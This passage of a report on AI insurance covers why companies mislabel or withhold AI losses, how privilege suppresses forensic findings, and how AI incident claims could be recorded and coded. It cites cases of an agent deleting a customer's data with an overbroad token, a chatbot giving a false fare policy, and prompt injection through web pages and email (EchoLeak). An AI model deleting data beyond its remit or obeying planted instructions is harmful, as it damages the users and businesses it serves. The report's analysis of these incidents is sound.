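After a company reports a loss, the people involved may describe it in different ways. Suppose an employee gives an agent too much access and it deletes a customer's data. "Human error", "software failure" and "AI failure" are all reasonable descriptions, but they can have different financial consequences:

| Cover available | Label that helps the insured company | Label that helps its insurer |
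|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy with an AI exclusion | Human error or software failure | AI failure |
| Ordinary policy with an AI sublimit | Human error or software failure | AI failure |
| Only a specialist AI policy | AI failure | Human error or software failure |

These incentives can affect the data even if neither side lies, because each can emphasise the facts that help its case. A researcher would need to know which policy the company was claiming under before relying on either account.

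Rosanes notes that a business may blame the developer of its AI agent, who may reply that the customer misconfigured the agent or gave it too much access. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (2026) summarises a report in which the broker WTW describes similar disputes among model developers, data providers, system integrators and users. WTW finds that when AI causes injury or property damage, courts typically pay less attention to whether AI was involved than to whether the company took reasonable care. A court could therefore decide such a case without examining how the AI failed.

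Someone suing a company usually wants the company's insurance to apply. Abraham and Sharkey estimate in *The Glaring Gap in Tort Theory* that liability insurance pays as much as 80–85% of damages for civil wrongs in the US. If the company's policy excludes AI, the plaintiff may do better to leave AI out of the complaint.

Lawyers already do this with another common exclusion. Liability policies rarely cover intentional injuries, so a lawyer whose client was deliberately hit with a baseball bat may sue for negligence instead of assault. *Liability Insurance as Tort Regulation* (Baker, 2005) quotes lawyers in Florida and Connecticut who described the practice openly. One said, "I couch my complaint in negligence". Defence lawyers confirmed it and said they had little reason to object, since arguing that their client had acted deliberately could leave the client without cover. Both sides can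 therefore prefer a record that misdescribes the event.

Baker acknowledges that interviews cannot show how common the practice is. Baker's later article, *Where's the Insurance in Mass Tort Litigation?*, found that lawyers who bring mass injury cases do not plan their strategy around the defendant's insurance unless the defendant is insolvent or close to it. Defendants in these cases typically pay settlements from their own funds and seek reimbursement from insurers later. Plaintiffs would therefore have more reason to leave AI out of a lawsuit against a company like PocketOS than out of one against Google.

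### The ruling on Meta's insurers

A complaint that alleges negligence may still fall outside a policy that covers only accidents. Meta faces thousands of lawsuits alleging that Facebook and Instagram harmed children, including about 3,400 on behalf of individual children and 1,700 from school districts and local governments. Its insurers asked a Delaware court to declare that they did not have to pay for Meta's defence. Their policies covered bodily injury only if an accident had caused it, and Meta argued that the complaints met this condition because they accused it of negligence.

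The Delaware Superior Court ruled for the insurers in February 2026 in *Hartford Casualty Insurance Co. v. Instagram, LLC*. Under California law, which applied, the facts a complaint alleges matter more than how it labels them. The complaints alleged that Meta had deliberately designed its platforms to maximise engagement. The judge held that a deliberate act is not an accident merely because the company did not intend the injury. To trigger cover, the complaints needed to describe an inadvertent act, such as a chainsaw slipping, or an unforeseen event that produced the harm. Meta argued that other people's harmful posts were such an event, but the judge disagreed because the complaints alleged that Meta had built the platforms to deliver engaging content of this kind.

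In March, a California jury found Meta negligent in one of the underlying cases, and Meta asked the Delaware judge to reconsider. The Delaware Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendants Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram LLC's Motion for Reargument* (2026) held that the verdict made no difference, because a company can be liable for negligence without having had an "accident" in the insurance sense. The insurers' duty to defend Meta depended on the allegations and on what they knew when Meta asked for their help. Meta appealed in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling* (2026).

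The judge found only that the complaints alleged deliberate conduct by Meta, not that the allegation was true. A researcher who took the cause of loss from this ruling would record "deliberate design", while one who took it from the jury's verdict would record "negligence". Because the judge and the jury were answering different questions, someone comparing the two entries could easily mistake them for a factual disagreement.

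The case did not involve an AI exclusion, but its reasoning could affect how plaintiffs write complaints about AI. If a complaint says an AI agent deleted a database but calls this a software error, a court that goes by the facts described rather than the label might still apply an AI exclusion. To avoid that risk, the plaintiff would have to leave the agent out of the complaint, which would remove more information than changing the label.

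Plaintiffs relying on accident cover would also have reason to emphasise slips, such as a mistyped permission, over business decisions, such as giving every agent broad access to save time. Safety researchers may care more about the business decision, since it could cause many failures. It is uncertain how much the ruling will matter for AI, because it is a trial court's interpretation of California law and concerns only accident cover. Tech E&O policies typically cover professional mistakes without requiring an accident.

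### What companies say when they apply

A company can also lose its cover over something it wrote before the loss. In April 2022, Travelers sold a $1 million cyber policy to International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. ICS suffered a ransomware attack in May, and Travelers sued in July to rescind the policy, which means cancelling it as if it had never existed. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reports that the chief executive had signed an application stating that the company used multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Travelers alleged that ICS used it only on its firewall (Reed Smith, 2022).

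In August, the two sides agreed to rescind the policy, so no court ruled on the allegations. Insurance Journal reports that the agreement ruled out cover for any past, present or future claim. The attack still happened, but it would not appear in a dataset of paid claims. If the insurer also removed the rescinded policy from its count of insured companies, the data would omit both the attack and a customer whose security was allegedly weaker than it had claimed.

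A company can also lose coverage by disclosing a possible error. When the law firm Callister changed insurers in 2013, it told the new one about a possible error in its work for a client. The application warned that the new policy would not cover any matter the firm listed. Callister had told its old insurer, Ironshore, about the matter only in renewal applications, not in a formal notice. The client sued in 2014, and both insurers refused to pay. Quirk reports that a federal court upheld both refusals, even though both insurers had written information about the alleged error.

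Questions about AI are likely to create similar problems. Insurers can use questionnaires to find out how their customers use AI, and CSIS reports that Beazley has made its questions about AI governance a condition of cover. But a company may not know the right answers. Its staff may use AI tools without permission, or a software supplier may add an AI agent to a product the company already uses.

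The law firm Miller Nash warns policyholders that an insurer facing an unexpected loss will search their application for missing or misleading statements. An AI failure could easily be such a loss if the policy was written without AI in mind. A company that said on its application that it did not use AI agents would reveal the error by reporting that an agent had deleted its data. It could then lose cover for unrelated claims as well.

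This risk adds to the cost of reporting. Suppose the company has other claims worth $500,000 and sees a 10% chance that reporting the AI failure will lead the insurer to rescind the policy. The expected cost of reporting rises by $50,000, from $90,000 to $140,000. If the company sees a 40% chance of payment on its $400,000 loss, the expected payment is $120,000. That would have covered the original cost of reporting but doesn't cover the new one, so the company will not report the loss.

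Questions about AI on insurance applications tell insurers more about their customers, but they can also discourage those customers from reporting failures that contradict their answers. An insurer could reduce this problem by promising not to rescind a policy over an honest mistake about AI use, but the applications it collects might then be less accurate, since companies would have less reason to check their answers.

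### What is known about unreported losses

The court cases are good evidence that companies can lose cover because of notice rules and application answers, but they do not show how often either one leads companies to stay silent. Much of the advice about reporting comes from brokers and from law firms that represent policyholders, and both earn money by helping companies deal with these risks. Their descriptions of common practice are useful but do not measure how common each practice is.

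Car insurance is a simple example of why people withhold valid claims. Many insurers raise a driver's premium after a claim, so a driver with minor damage may save money by paying for the repair. If a repair costs $900 and the deductible is $500, a claim would bring in $400. But if the driver's premium then rose by $150 a year for three years, the driver would pay an extra $450. Actuaries call this behaviour "hunger for bonus", after the discount that drivers get for staying claim-free.

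Companies with an AI loss face a similar calculation, but the results may well differ. Drivers usually know that their policy covers a collision and can often find out how a claim would affect their premium. A company with an AI loss may be unsure about both, and its brokers and lawyers may urge it to notify its insurers as a precaution. The driver example supports the idea that reporting costs matter, but it is no basis for estimating how many AI losses companies withhold.

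Some losses below the retention reach official data. Baker cites a Texas report on liability claims in 2002, in which businesses paid $41 million in settlements within their own deductibles, compared with $1.8 billion in total liability payments. A regulator can therefore collect data on losses that insurers do not pay, although these figures do not show how many such losses went unreported.

No one appears to have published a measurement of the share of AI losses that companies keep from their insurers, or of how that share changes with policy wording. The Gallagher research that Regulation Tomorrow cites comes closest, but its one-in-five figure is a share of insurance professionals, not of companies or losses. A broker with 500 clients would count the same whether one of them had suffered a loss or 50 had. The professionals could also report only the losses they knew about, so the survey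 missed any that clients hid from them.

Counts of public incidents don't show how much companies withhold from insurers either. WTW's report found that AI-related incidents rose by roughly 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, but such counts may include incidents that never led to a claim, and they miss the many claims that never become public. To measure withholding directly, researchers would need to compare a list of AI failures from a source other than insurers, such as companies' internal incident logs, with the notices those companies sent to their insurers.

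## How to preserve the findings of an investigation

Even when a company reports an AI failure and its insurer pays, the claim file may not explain what caused the failure. That explanation usually has to come from outside technical investigators. In cyber insurance, those investigators often write no report, or write one that the insurer never sees. AI insurance could have the same problem if it follows Trout and colleagues' recommendation to copy much of the cyber response system, in which insurers send customers to approved lawyers.

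### Why a lawyer hires the investigators

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) reports that the emergency number on a cyber policy may connect the insured company directly to a law firm on the insurer's approved panel. The lawyer, known as a breach coach, hires and directs a forensic firm to find out how the attackers got in. The security company CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

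The lawyer's involvement is meant to keep the findings from anyone who later sues. Legal privilege can extend to experts who help a lawyer give advice or prepare for a lawsuit. It does not cover the underlying facts, so plaintiffs can still demand the server logs, but they may have to pay their own expert to interpret them.

To get this protection, a company has to show that the investigation served a legal purpose rather than a business one, but most investigations serve both. After its 2013 data breach, the retailer Target ran two investigations. The payment card companies required the first, and Target accepted that plaintiffs could see it. Target's lawyers supervised the second, and a court protected it.

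Capital One was less successful. In 2019 a breach exposed the personal data of 100 million of its customers. Its law firm directed an investigation by the security firm Mandiant, whose report set out a timeline, the controls that had failed and the recommended fixes. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give the report to the plaintiffs, because the bank had not shown that it would have looked any different without the threat of a lawsuit. Courts also ruled against the law firm Clark Hill and the convenience store chain Rutter's in 2021. Lawyers adapted to what the judges had objected to:

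| What counted against the company | How lawyers responded |
|---|---|
| Mandiant already worked for Capital One | Hire investigators who have never worked for the company |
| Technical staff received the report (Capital One, Clark Hill) | Limit the findings to a few decision-makers |
| The report recommended security improvements (Clark Hill) | Leave out recommendations |
| Investigators worked alongside IT staff (Rutter's) | Route important conversations through the lawyer |

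Each response makes legal sense, but together they keep the findings from the people who could fix the problem.

### What lawyers, investigators and insurers said

Schwarcz and colleagues conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged a written final report, and about half usually told the forensic firm not to write one. One lawyer estimated that three-quarters of investigations produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and that at most a quarter did afterwards.

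Lawyers also shaped the reports that investigators did write. One lawyer told them to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want a report to call a server vulnerable. Lawyers also worried about recommendations, because a company might ignore them. If a report lists nine fixes, the company makes three, and one of the other six would have stopped the next attack, the list becomes evidence of negligence.

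Lawyers were more willing to allow a report when the company's security had been good. This could badly bias a dataset built from reports. Suppose attackers hit 50 companies with good security and 50 with poor security, and investigators write reports on 40 of the first group and 5 of the second. A researcher with all 45 reports would find that 89% of the victims had good security, and might conclude that security makes little difference.

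Insurers "virtually never" received written findings. The lawyer usually phoned them instead, and one insurer called this a "game of telephone" in which it was hard to get straight answers to simple questions. A broker said lawyers sometimes presented slides but would not let insurers copy or photograph them.

Lawyers said that sharing a report with the insurer might forfeit the report's legal protection. Several doubted that it would, because courts generally let a company share privileged material with a liability insurer that has a common interest in its defence. But no court had directly decided whether this applied to cyber insurers. Some lawyers also feared that the insurer would use the report to refuse the claim or raise the premium.

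Insurers mostly accepted this arrangement because they would have to pay for a lawsuit if the investigation report helped plaintiffs, and they could lose customers by demanding it. Staff who set prices wanted the reports more than claims staff did, and one insurer said that most of the industry would not know how to read them. An insurer can therefore save money on one claim but lose information that would help it understand later ones.

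The interviews are good evidence of how the practice works and why, but they cannot show how common it is, as Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge. The sample was strong in one respect, since it included lawyers from 70% of the law firms that worked with more than two major cyber insurers. Practice may also have changed since 2022. One insurer had already drafted policy wording that required customers to hand over every investigator's report, and another had refused to pay a claim until it received one.

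Lawyers may also overstate the need for secrecy. Most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit, and Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that specialist law firms emphasise the risk of one partly because doing so keeps them in charge of the response.

### Why companies keep AI incidents to themselves

AI companies have similar reasons to avoid writing things down, according to McGregor's *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026). McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and had hoped that companies would contribute their own incidents to a shared network of databases, but eight years later few do. A detailed, honest record of an AI failure helps engineers, but it can also help plaintiffs, who must prove a harm to win damages. McGregor thinks this risk is growing as courts start to treat software as a product that can be defective, and cites the March 2026 verdict against Meta and Google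 over social media addiction.

Many companies instead collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and reports of model flaws. These can help engineers without describing anyone as harmed. McGregor advises companies to also collect incidents internally and have in-house lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. McGregor and Arcadia Impact are working on how to do this, so the procedure is still untested.

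Suppose a hosting company learned of several deletions like the one at PocketOS. Its lawyers might give engineers only one requirement, to delay every deletion by 48 hours, including those requested by software. Customers would be safer, but an outside researcher would see at most the new delay, and couldn't tell from it how many customers had lost data, whether agents or people had sent the commands, or which earlier safeguards had failed.

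This may still be better than no internal record, since the company at least learns from its failures, but researchers could not use it to count incidents or compare companies. A company could partly address this by publishing each requirement with a date and a general reason, such as "an agent used a credential for a purpose its owner had not intended". Its lawyers might object even to that, because the date could show when the company first knew about the danger.

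### Records an AI investigation needs

Investigators also need records that existed before the lawyers arrived. When an agent causes a loss without any intruder, as at PocketOS, they have to establish what the agent knew, what it could do and what it did. These are the main records to keep:

- Prompts, including the system's standing instructions as well as the user's request.
- Retrieved context, meaning the documents, web pages and stored memory that the model drew on.
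- The model version, with its provider, settings and safety filters.
- Tool calls, which are the commands the agent sent to other software, in order and with the responses.
- Credentials, including which token or account the agent used and what it permitted.
- Approvals, including who gave them and whether anyone overrode a safeguard.
- Outputs, such as text, code or payments, and their effect on the business.

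Leung and colleagues add records of the loss itself, such as the incident timeline and the calculation of lost income, so that an insurer can connect the agent's behaviour to the claim.

Some of this evidence disappears quickly. Trout and colleagues point out that an agent may follow a malicious instruction hidden on a web page that later changes or vanishes. The log has to keep a copy of what the agent read, because a link to the page would then be useless. Even a perfect copy may not be enough if someone planted a false instruction in an agent's memory, because investigators also need to know where the instruction came from and whether any filter flagged it.

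Leung and colleagues think a record of the model, settings, inputs and actions is enough to investigate most claims without replaying the failure exactly. If the parties dispute whether the model itself was at fault, Trout and colleagues suggest running the same prompts on it without the customer's additional software. This test requires the version involved in the incident, which the vendor may have withdrawn by the time of the claim.

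A company should therefore settle access to the vendor's records when it signs the contract. Leung and colleagues recommend clauses that require the vendor to disclose model versions, retain logs and cooperate after an incident. A company that uses AI features inside ordinary office software may have only the logs the vendor lets it export.

Preserving records can conflict with privacy law, because prompts and retrieved documents often contain personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how long companies can keep such data. Leung and colleagues suggest keeping only the records needed to reconstruct a loss, for as long as a claim remains possible, and replacing names with codes whose key is stored separately. If a company deletes its logs after 90 days and a customer sues after a year, nobody will be able to check the company's account.

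### Scoring the evidence

Leung and colleagues developed the CER framework to assess whether a company could prove an AI loss and recover it from an insurer. It gives three separate scores from 0 to 3:

| Score | Control boundary (C) | Evidence reconstruction (E) | Insurance response (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing technical stops the prohibited action | No usable reconstruction | No clear cover, or an exclusion applies |
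| 1 | Partial controls that the system may bypass | Some logs, but incomplete or unconnected | Silent or uncertain cover |
| 2 | Working controls that the company monitors | Logs kept and linked across the main systems | Express cover with significant limits |
| 3 | Controls continuously measured against set criteria | Records from which an outsider can judge cause and loss | Cover designed for this kind of AI loss |

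An instruction such as "do not touch production" does not count as a control if the agent can still touch production, so PocketOS scores 0 for control. It scores 2 for evidence and 1 for insurance.

The evidence score depends on whether investigators can reconstruct the system's state as well as the event. Railway's log of the delete command could show how the data disappeared. To explain why the agent could delete it, investigators would also need the agent's instructions, the file where it found the token, and the token's permissions.

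The score of 2 for PocketOS is generous, because Leung and colleagues had no access to the logs and based it on public accounts, which suggest that the necessary records exist. The Air Canada chatbot case scores only 1 for evidence. The customer kept the chatbot's answer, but the tribunal's public decision does not show that the airline produced the prompts, the model version or the source of the answer.

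Researchers should record the three scores separately instead of using the framework's overall labels. The framework labels any loss with a control score of 0 "unbounded", however good the evidence. A perfectly documented deletion with that score would get the same label as one with no logs, although researchers could learn much only from the first. The framework also excludes losses in which an outsider only used AI as a tool, such as the deepfake fraud against Arup.

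Nobody has yet tested the scores on a large set of claims or measured how often different people would give the same loss the same score. Leung and colleagues also warn that if insurers start to use the scores in pricing, companies may keep only the records that make them look good.

### Whether insurers will demand better evidence

Insurers could make good records a condition of cover, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers will do much to make AI safer. Cyber insurers relied on long questionnaires that missed important technical details. They often could not tell, even from their own claims, which security measures worked, partly because the lawyers they supplied sometimes did not want a record of the safeguards in place. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to help customers limit their liability without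 reducing the underlying risk. They make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and could be frequent enough to study.

Trout (2026), who completed the research before joining AIUC, replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurers profit from preventing losses and have often prevented them. For example, cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on requiring certain controls, such as multifactor authentication. After US laws in the 1910s made employers clearly liable for injuries to their workers, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into workplaces, and injury rates fell by 50% between 1926 and 1945.

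These examples show that insurers can promote safety, but not that they can do so for AI. Technology also improved between 1926 and 1945, so insurers cannot take credit for the whole decline. An injured worker knows about the injury and has a reason to claim, while an AI agent's error may go unnoticed. Scanning can reveal that a company lacks a safeguard, but not why a safeguard failed in a particular incident.

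The two sides agree about the problem with investigations. Trout concedes that lawyers supplied by cyber insurers have sometimes stopped forensic firms from sharing findings even with the company that was attacked, and says only a change in public policy can fix this. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require reporting. Their main remaining disagreement is about whether insurers would use better information to make AI safer.

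### Four remedies and what they cost claimants

A claimant, such as a rental company that lost bookings at PocketOS, may need the investigation's findings to prove negligence. A remedy that encourages companies to write candid reports can therefore make it harder for those they harmed to win compensation.

Insurers could act without a new law by requiring a structured report before they settle a major claim, as Trout and colleagues recommend. The report would cover the AI system, the conditions around it and the agent's own errors. Trout and colleagues also want investigators to examine management decisions, such as whether the company ignored warnings from testing. But a company would have to create the document that its lawyers fear, and might prefer an insurer that did not ask for it. Claimants would benefit if a court let them see the report, but they could wait longer for their money.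 They could also go unpaid if the company refused to produce a report, lost its cover and could not afford the damages. An insurer could avoid both problems by requiring the report only when a company claims for its own losses.

Companies could also keep a factual report separate from legal advice, as Target did. Claimants could use the factual report, so they would lose little, although the most candid explanation of the cause might end up in the lawyers' version. The main obstacle is expense. None of the lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed ran two investigations mainly to protect privilege, and Target ran two only because the card companies already required one of them. AI companies would probably need a similar outside requirement.

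Legislators could instead protect the report. Schwarcz and colleagues propose a privilege that would apply after any cyber breach, whoever investigated it. The company would keep the privilege even if it shared the findings with insurers or regulators, so insurers could demand full reports without helping plaintiffs. An equivalent for AI would remove the main legal reason for not writing findings down, but it would harm claimants more directly than the other options. Under such a law, the Capital One plaintiffs would not have received Mandiant's report. A rental company that lost $30,000 and was denied a similar report could hardly pay an expert $50,000 to reconstruct the failure from raw logs.

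For this reason, Schwarcz and colleagues would also require companies to disclose specific evidence. In one version, an independent process would preserve logs and copies of disks after a serious breach and make them available to plaintiffs. In another, software would turn the evidence into a basic report, which would help claimants who could not afford an expert. For AI, the evidence would have to include prompts, tool calls and the other records listed above. Researchers would need a separate right of access, because a report that a company can safely share with its insurer may not be available to anyone else.

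Trout and colleagues also want courts to change their rules so that companies gain less by hiding or destroying incident data. But they warn against giving companies blanket immunity in exchange for meeting a safety standard. Protecting a report makes a claim harder to prove, but immunity could prevent the claim altogether.

Mandatory disclosure would usually help claimants if they could see what companies disclosed. Trout and colleagues recommend it for severe AI incidents. But lawyers were telling investigators not to write reports even though US states already required companies to disclose breaches of personal data. Those laws require few details about how a breach happened, so a company can comply without explaining the cause. A useful AI law would have to specify the evidence and analysis companies must provide. Because a company cannot disclose the results of tests it chose not to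 run, the law might also need to require an independent investigator, as the payment card industry does.

McGregor notes that California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require reports only for the most serious or safety-critical incidents, so a deletion like the one at PocketOS might not have to be reported.

Trout would go further for catastrophic harms and make AI developers liable without proof of negligence. Claimants could then win without a report showing what the developer had done wrong, so the developer would have less reason to suppress one. But the proposal would not help the rental company, whose loss was far from catastrophic. The rental company would still have to prove its case from whatever PocketOS, Cursor and Railway had kept.

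## How to classify an AI-related claim

Researchers can make little use of a claim, even one with good evidence, if they cannot find it or compare it with others. They would learn more if insurers had separate fields for AI's role, the failure, the harm and the insurer's decision than if insurers added a single "AI" label. The label would make AI claims easier to find, but it would group together losses that have almost nothing in common.

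### Why one label is not enough

PocketOS looks very different from two other well-known AI losses. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the chatbot on the airline's website told a customer that they could claim a bereavement fare, a discount for people travelling because of a death, after buying a ticket. The airline in fact required customers to apply before booking. According to Leung and colleagues, a tribunal in British Columbia awarded the customer CAD 812.02 in February 2024, of which CAD 650.88 was the difference in fares and the rest was interest and fees. The tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and did not accept that the chatbot was legally distinct from the company.

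The other loss is the deepfake fraud that cost the engineering firm Arup about $25 million.

A search for "AI" would return all three cases, but each company needed a different fix. PocketOS needed to restrict what its agent could delete, Air Canada needed to tie its chatbot's answers to its fare policy, and Arup needed a better way to confirm payment instructions. The two known losses average about $12.5 million, which is far from either one.

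The label also mixes up what happened, why it happened, who is liable and which policy pays, though any of these can change without the others. If a call-centre employee had given the Air Canada customer the same wrong answer, the harm and probably the liability would have been the same, but the cause would have differed. If PocketOS had held a policy with an AI exclusion, only the insurer's response would have changed.

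Even a single label, such as "AI harm", can produce different results depending on how it is defined. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* show incidents coded by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET counts an event as AI harm only if coders can directly link a harm someone experienced to an AI system's behaviour. The coded incidents include 16 in law enforcement and 15 in health and social work. Of these, 14 in law enforcement but only seven in health and social work meet CSET's definition.

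### What existing schemes record

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the OECD, is a good starting point for classifying AI's role in a loss. Its framework has 29 fields, seven of them mandatory. One mandatory field describes how the AI system relates to the incident, and a reporter can choose more than one of six answers: direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, overreliance and intentional misuse, human error, and failure to comply with the law.

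The framework lists "overreliance and intentional misuse" as a single answer, so a coder could choose it for both the customer who trusted Air Canada's chatbot and the criminals who deceived Arup. The framework also makes the system's version, its autonomy and the size of the loss optional, and has no field for the system's permissions or an insurer's response.

A researcher who combines datasets needs to check how each one numbers its levels of autonomy. Perset and colleagues use four levels, from a system that only supports a human to one that acts with no human involved. CSET uses three levels and numbers them in the opposite order, so its level 1 is the most autonomous. Copying CSET's numbers into a dataset where higher means more autonomous would reverse the findings on autonomy.

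Autonomy is also different from permission. An agent that needs approval for every command may still hold a token that can delete everything, and a chatbot that runs unsupervised may only be able to answer questions. PocketOS's loss depended as much on what the token allowed as on the agent acting alone.

The AI Incident Database's *GMF* taxonomy (goals, methods and failures) is one of two schemes that deal with causes in more detail. Its labels for technical failures include "unsafe exposure or access", which would suit PocketOS. Coders mark each label as "known" if it almost certainly applies and "potential" if it probably does. They can attach the supporting passage and explain their reasoning, so others can check the label. But the coders work from public reports, and Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) note in *From Incidents to Insights* that media reports generally lack the technical detail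 developers need to learn how to avoid the same failure.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, treat an incident as the result of a chain of causes, which they divide into three groups:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, its standing instructions and the software around the model.
- Contextual factors come from the particular situation, including the task, the tools the agent could use and the information it received.
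- Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

In the PocketOS incident, the token's excessive permissions were a contextual factor, and the agent's decision to use the token to delete a volume was a cognitive error. If the agent's software had no check on destructive commands, that would be a system factor. These problems would need different repairs, which different companies would have to make.

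This level of detail matters because broad categories can hide differences. Ezell and colleagues cite two crashes of the same type of self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after the car misidentified a stop sign. A coder could record the same harm and technical cause for both crashes, although an engineer would have to fix a different problem in each.

Sometimes the records do not allow such a precise answer. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's filters had missed the instructions, but not whether the model had failed to recognise them as malicious or had recognised them and complied anyway. A coder in that position should enter "unknown" for the cognitive error instead of choosing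 the more likely explanation.

Security analysts have their own scheme, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing (VERIS). According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Mapping Methodology*, analysts record who acted, what they did, which assets they affected, and how. The Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* counts deletion as a loss of availability and includes actors who contributed by accident. The PocketOS incident fits VERIS well, although the analyst would have to decide whether the actor was the agent, the person who created the token, or both. The Air Canada case fits poorly, because the chatbot's answer damaged none of the airline's data or systems.

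Banks classify their losses under rules from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards. Its *OPE25 Standardised approach* has seven types of loss event. An AI failure could easily fit more than one, so two careful banks could file the same loss differently. The rules list "model errors" under product flaws and "model / system misoperation" under processing failures. A fraud like Arup's should count as external fraud because outsiders committed it, but the rules list "account takeover / impersonation" under internal fraud.

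The Basel rules require much better financial records. A bank has to identify the gross loss, what its insurers paid and what it recovered from others. It also has to record when the event happened, when the bank discovered it and when the loss entered its accounts. But the minimum threshold is €20,000, so a bank could leave out a loss as small as Air Canada's, as well as any near miss.

European bank regulators have added a way to track causes that cut across the seven types. ORX's *EBA finalises new operational risk event taxonomy* (2025) describes "attributes", or flags, that a bank can apply to any type of event, including one for cyber. BDO puts the number of flags at 15, and experts cited in WatersTechnology's *New EBA taxonomy could help integrate emerging op risks* think such flags could help banks track AI. This supports recording AI separately from the type of loss. But a yes-or-no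 AI flag, like a single label, does not show what AI did.

Two schemes were written with insurance in mind. Trout and colleagues list fields for a shared incident database, including the model, product version, type of harm, estimated loss, root causes and any forensic data. They call the list preliminary, and it has no field for AI's role or for whether an insurer paid. The starter schema for the CER framework covers insurance, the limits on the system and the quality of the evidence, but has no separate columns for harm type or loss amount.

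The CER schema would also leave out the Arup case, where AI was only the criminals' tool. Leung and colleagues would count a deepfake that fooled a company's AI customer service agent, but not one that fooled an employee. That distinction makes sense for deciding whether a company controlled its own AI, but a researcher studying criminal uses of AI needs both kinds of case.

| Scheme | Most useful fields | Main gaps for claims research |
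|---|---|---|
| CSET, in the AI Incident Database | Harm, sector, autonomy | Insurance response |
| GMF, in the AI Incident Database | Technical failure, supporting text, confidence | Harm type, loss amount, insurance response |
| OECD framework, by Perset and colleagues | AI's role, version, autonomy, harm type | Permissions, evidence quality, insurance response |
| Ezell and colleagues | Causes, version, tools and access | Loss amount, insurance response |
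| Trout and colleagues | Model, harm type, loss, forensic data | AI's role, insurance response, confidence |
| CER, by Leung and colleagues | Limits on the system, evidence quality, insurance response | Harm type, loss amount, outside attacks that use AI |
| VERIS | Actor, action, asset, effect | AI's role in any of the four main categories |
| Basel event types | Gross loss, recoveries, dates | AI's role, version, permissions, near misses |

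Datasets that use different fields are hard to combine. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compared the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, another public collection of AI incidents, and found only six compatible fields: the incident's number, title, description and date, and the system's developer and deployer. None of these fields records the cause, the harm or the loss.

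### Ten fields for coding a claim

The ten fields below are a proposal for combining the most useful parts of existing schemes, none of which is sufficient alone. Nobody has tested the combination on real claims.

| Field | What the coder enters | Closest existing model |
|---|---|---|
| AI's role | Cause, tool, failed product, background, none or unknown | Perset and colleagues |
| Model and version | Provider, model, product and version | Trout and colleagues |
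| Autonomy and permissions | Who had to approve the system's actions, and what it could do | CSET for autonomy, CER for permissions |
| Failure and contributing causes | One sentence on what went wrong, then each cause | Ezell and colleagues |
| Harm type | For example, bodily injury, property damage, financial loss, privacy or discrimination | Trout and colleagues |
| Loss amount | Gross loss, insurance payment and other recoveries | Basel rules |
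| Near miss or harm | Near miss, harm, or harm that someone later reversed | CSET |
| Insurance response | Policy, AI wording, decision and reason | CER |
| Evidence quality | 0 to 3 | CER |
| Coder's confidence | Known, probable or unknown, for each main entry | GMF |

AI is a cause if its output or action contributed materially to the loss. It is a tool if someone deliberately used it to cause harm. It is a failed product if the claim is against the company that supplied it. It is background if it was present but made no material difference, as when a company that sells AI software has an ordinary office fire.

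AI's role depends on whose claim it is. In a claim for PocketOS's own losses, the agent was a cause. If PocketOS sued Cursor, the insurer handling Cursor's claim would record the same agent as a failed product. Each claim therefore needs its own entry for AI's role, and both need the same event number so that a researcher does not count the deletion twice.

A coder should enter "none" for AI involvement only if someone checked and found none, and "unknown" if nobody checked. Suppose adjusters checked 200 of 1,000 claims and found that AI was involved in 20. The other 800 are unknown. Entering them as "none" would suggest that AI was involved in 2% of all claims, although adjusters found it in 10% of the claims they checked.

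The gross loss is usually the best measure of harm. If a company loses $900,000, its insurer pays $500,000 and a vendor refunds $100,000, the company's net loss is $300,000. A researcher who used either the insurer's payment or the net loss would understate what the failure cost.

Near misses need their own entry because a recorded loss of zero can also mean that nobody calculated the loss. CSET's *Adding structure to AI harm* (2023) similarly separates harm that occurred from harm that may occur.

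The insurance field should record the insurer's actual decision, not CER's insurance score. That score combines what the market offers, what the company bought and what the policy covers, so two companies with identical AI systems can get different scores. It is also worth recording the reason for a refusal, as CER does, because an exclusion, a missing policy and an unmet condition have different implications for the data.

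Evidence quality and confidence can differ. The evidence in the Air Canada case scores only 1, but a coder can still be confident that the chatbot gave the wrong answer, because the customer kept a copy. Conversely, experts might disagree about why an agent acted as it did even when complete logs show exactly what it did.

### Mixed causes, allegations and new facts

Most AI failures also involve people and ordinary software, so coders should record every cause that contributed materially to the loss. Leung and colleagues count an AI system's behaviour if it was a substantial factor and leave it out if its part was trivial. They judge this from the chain of events, not from whether the workflow included AI.

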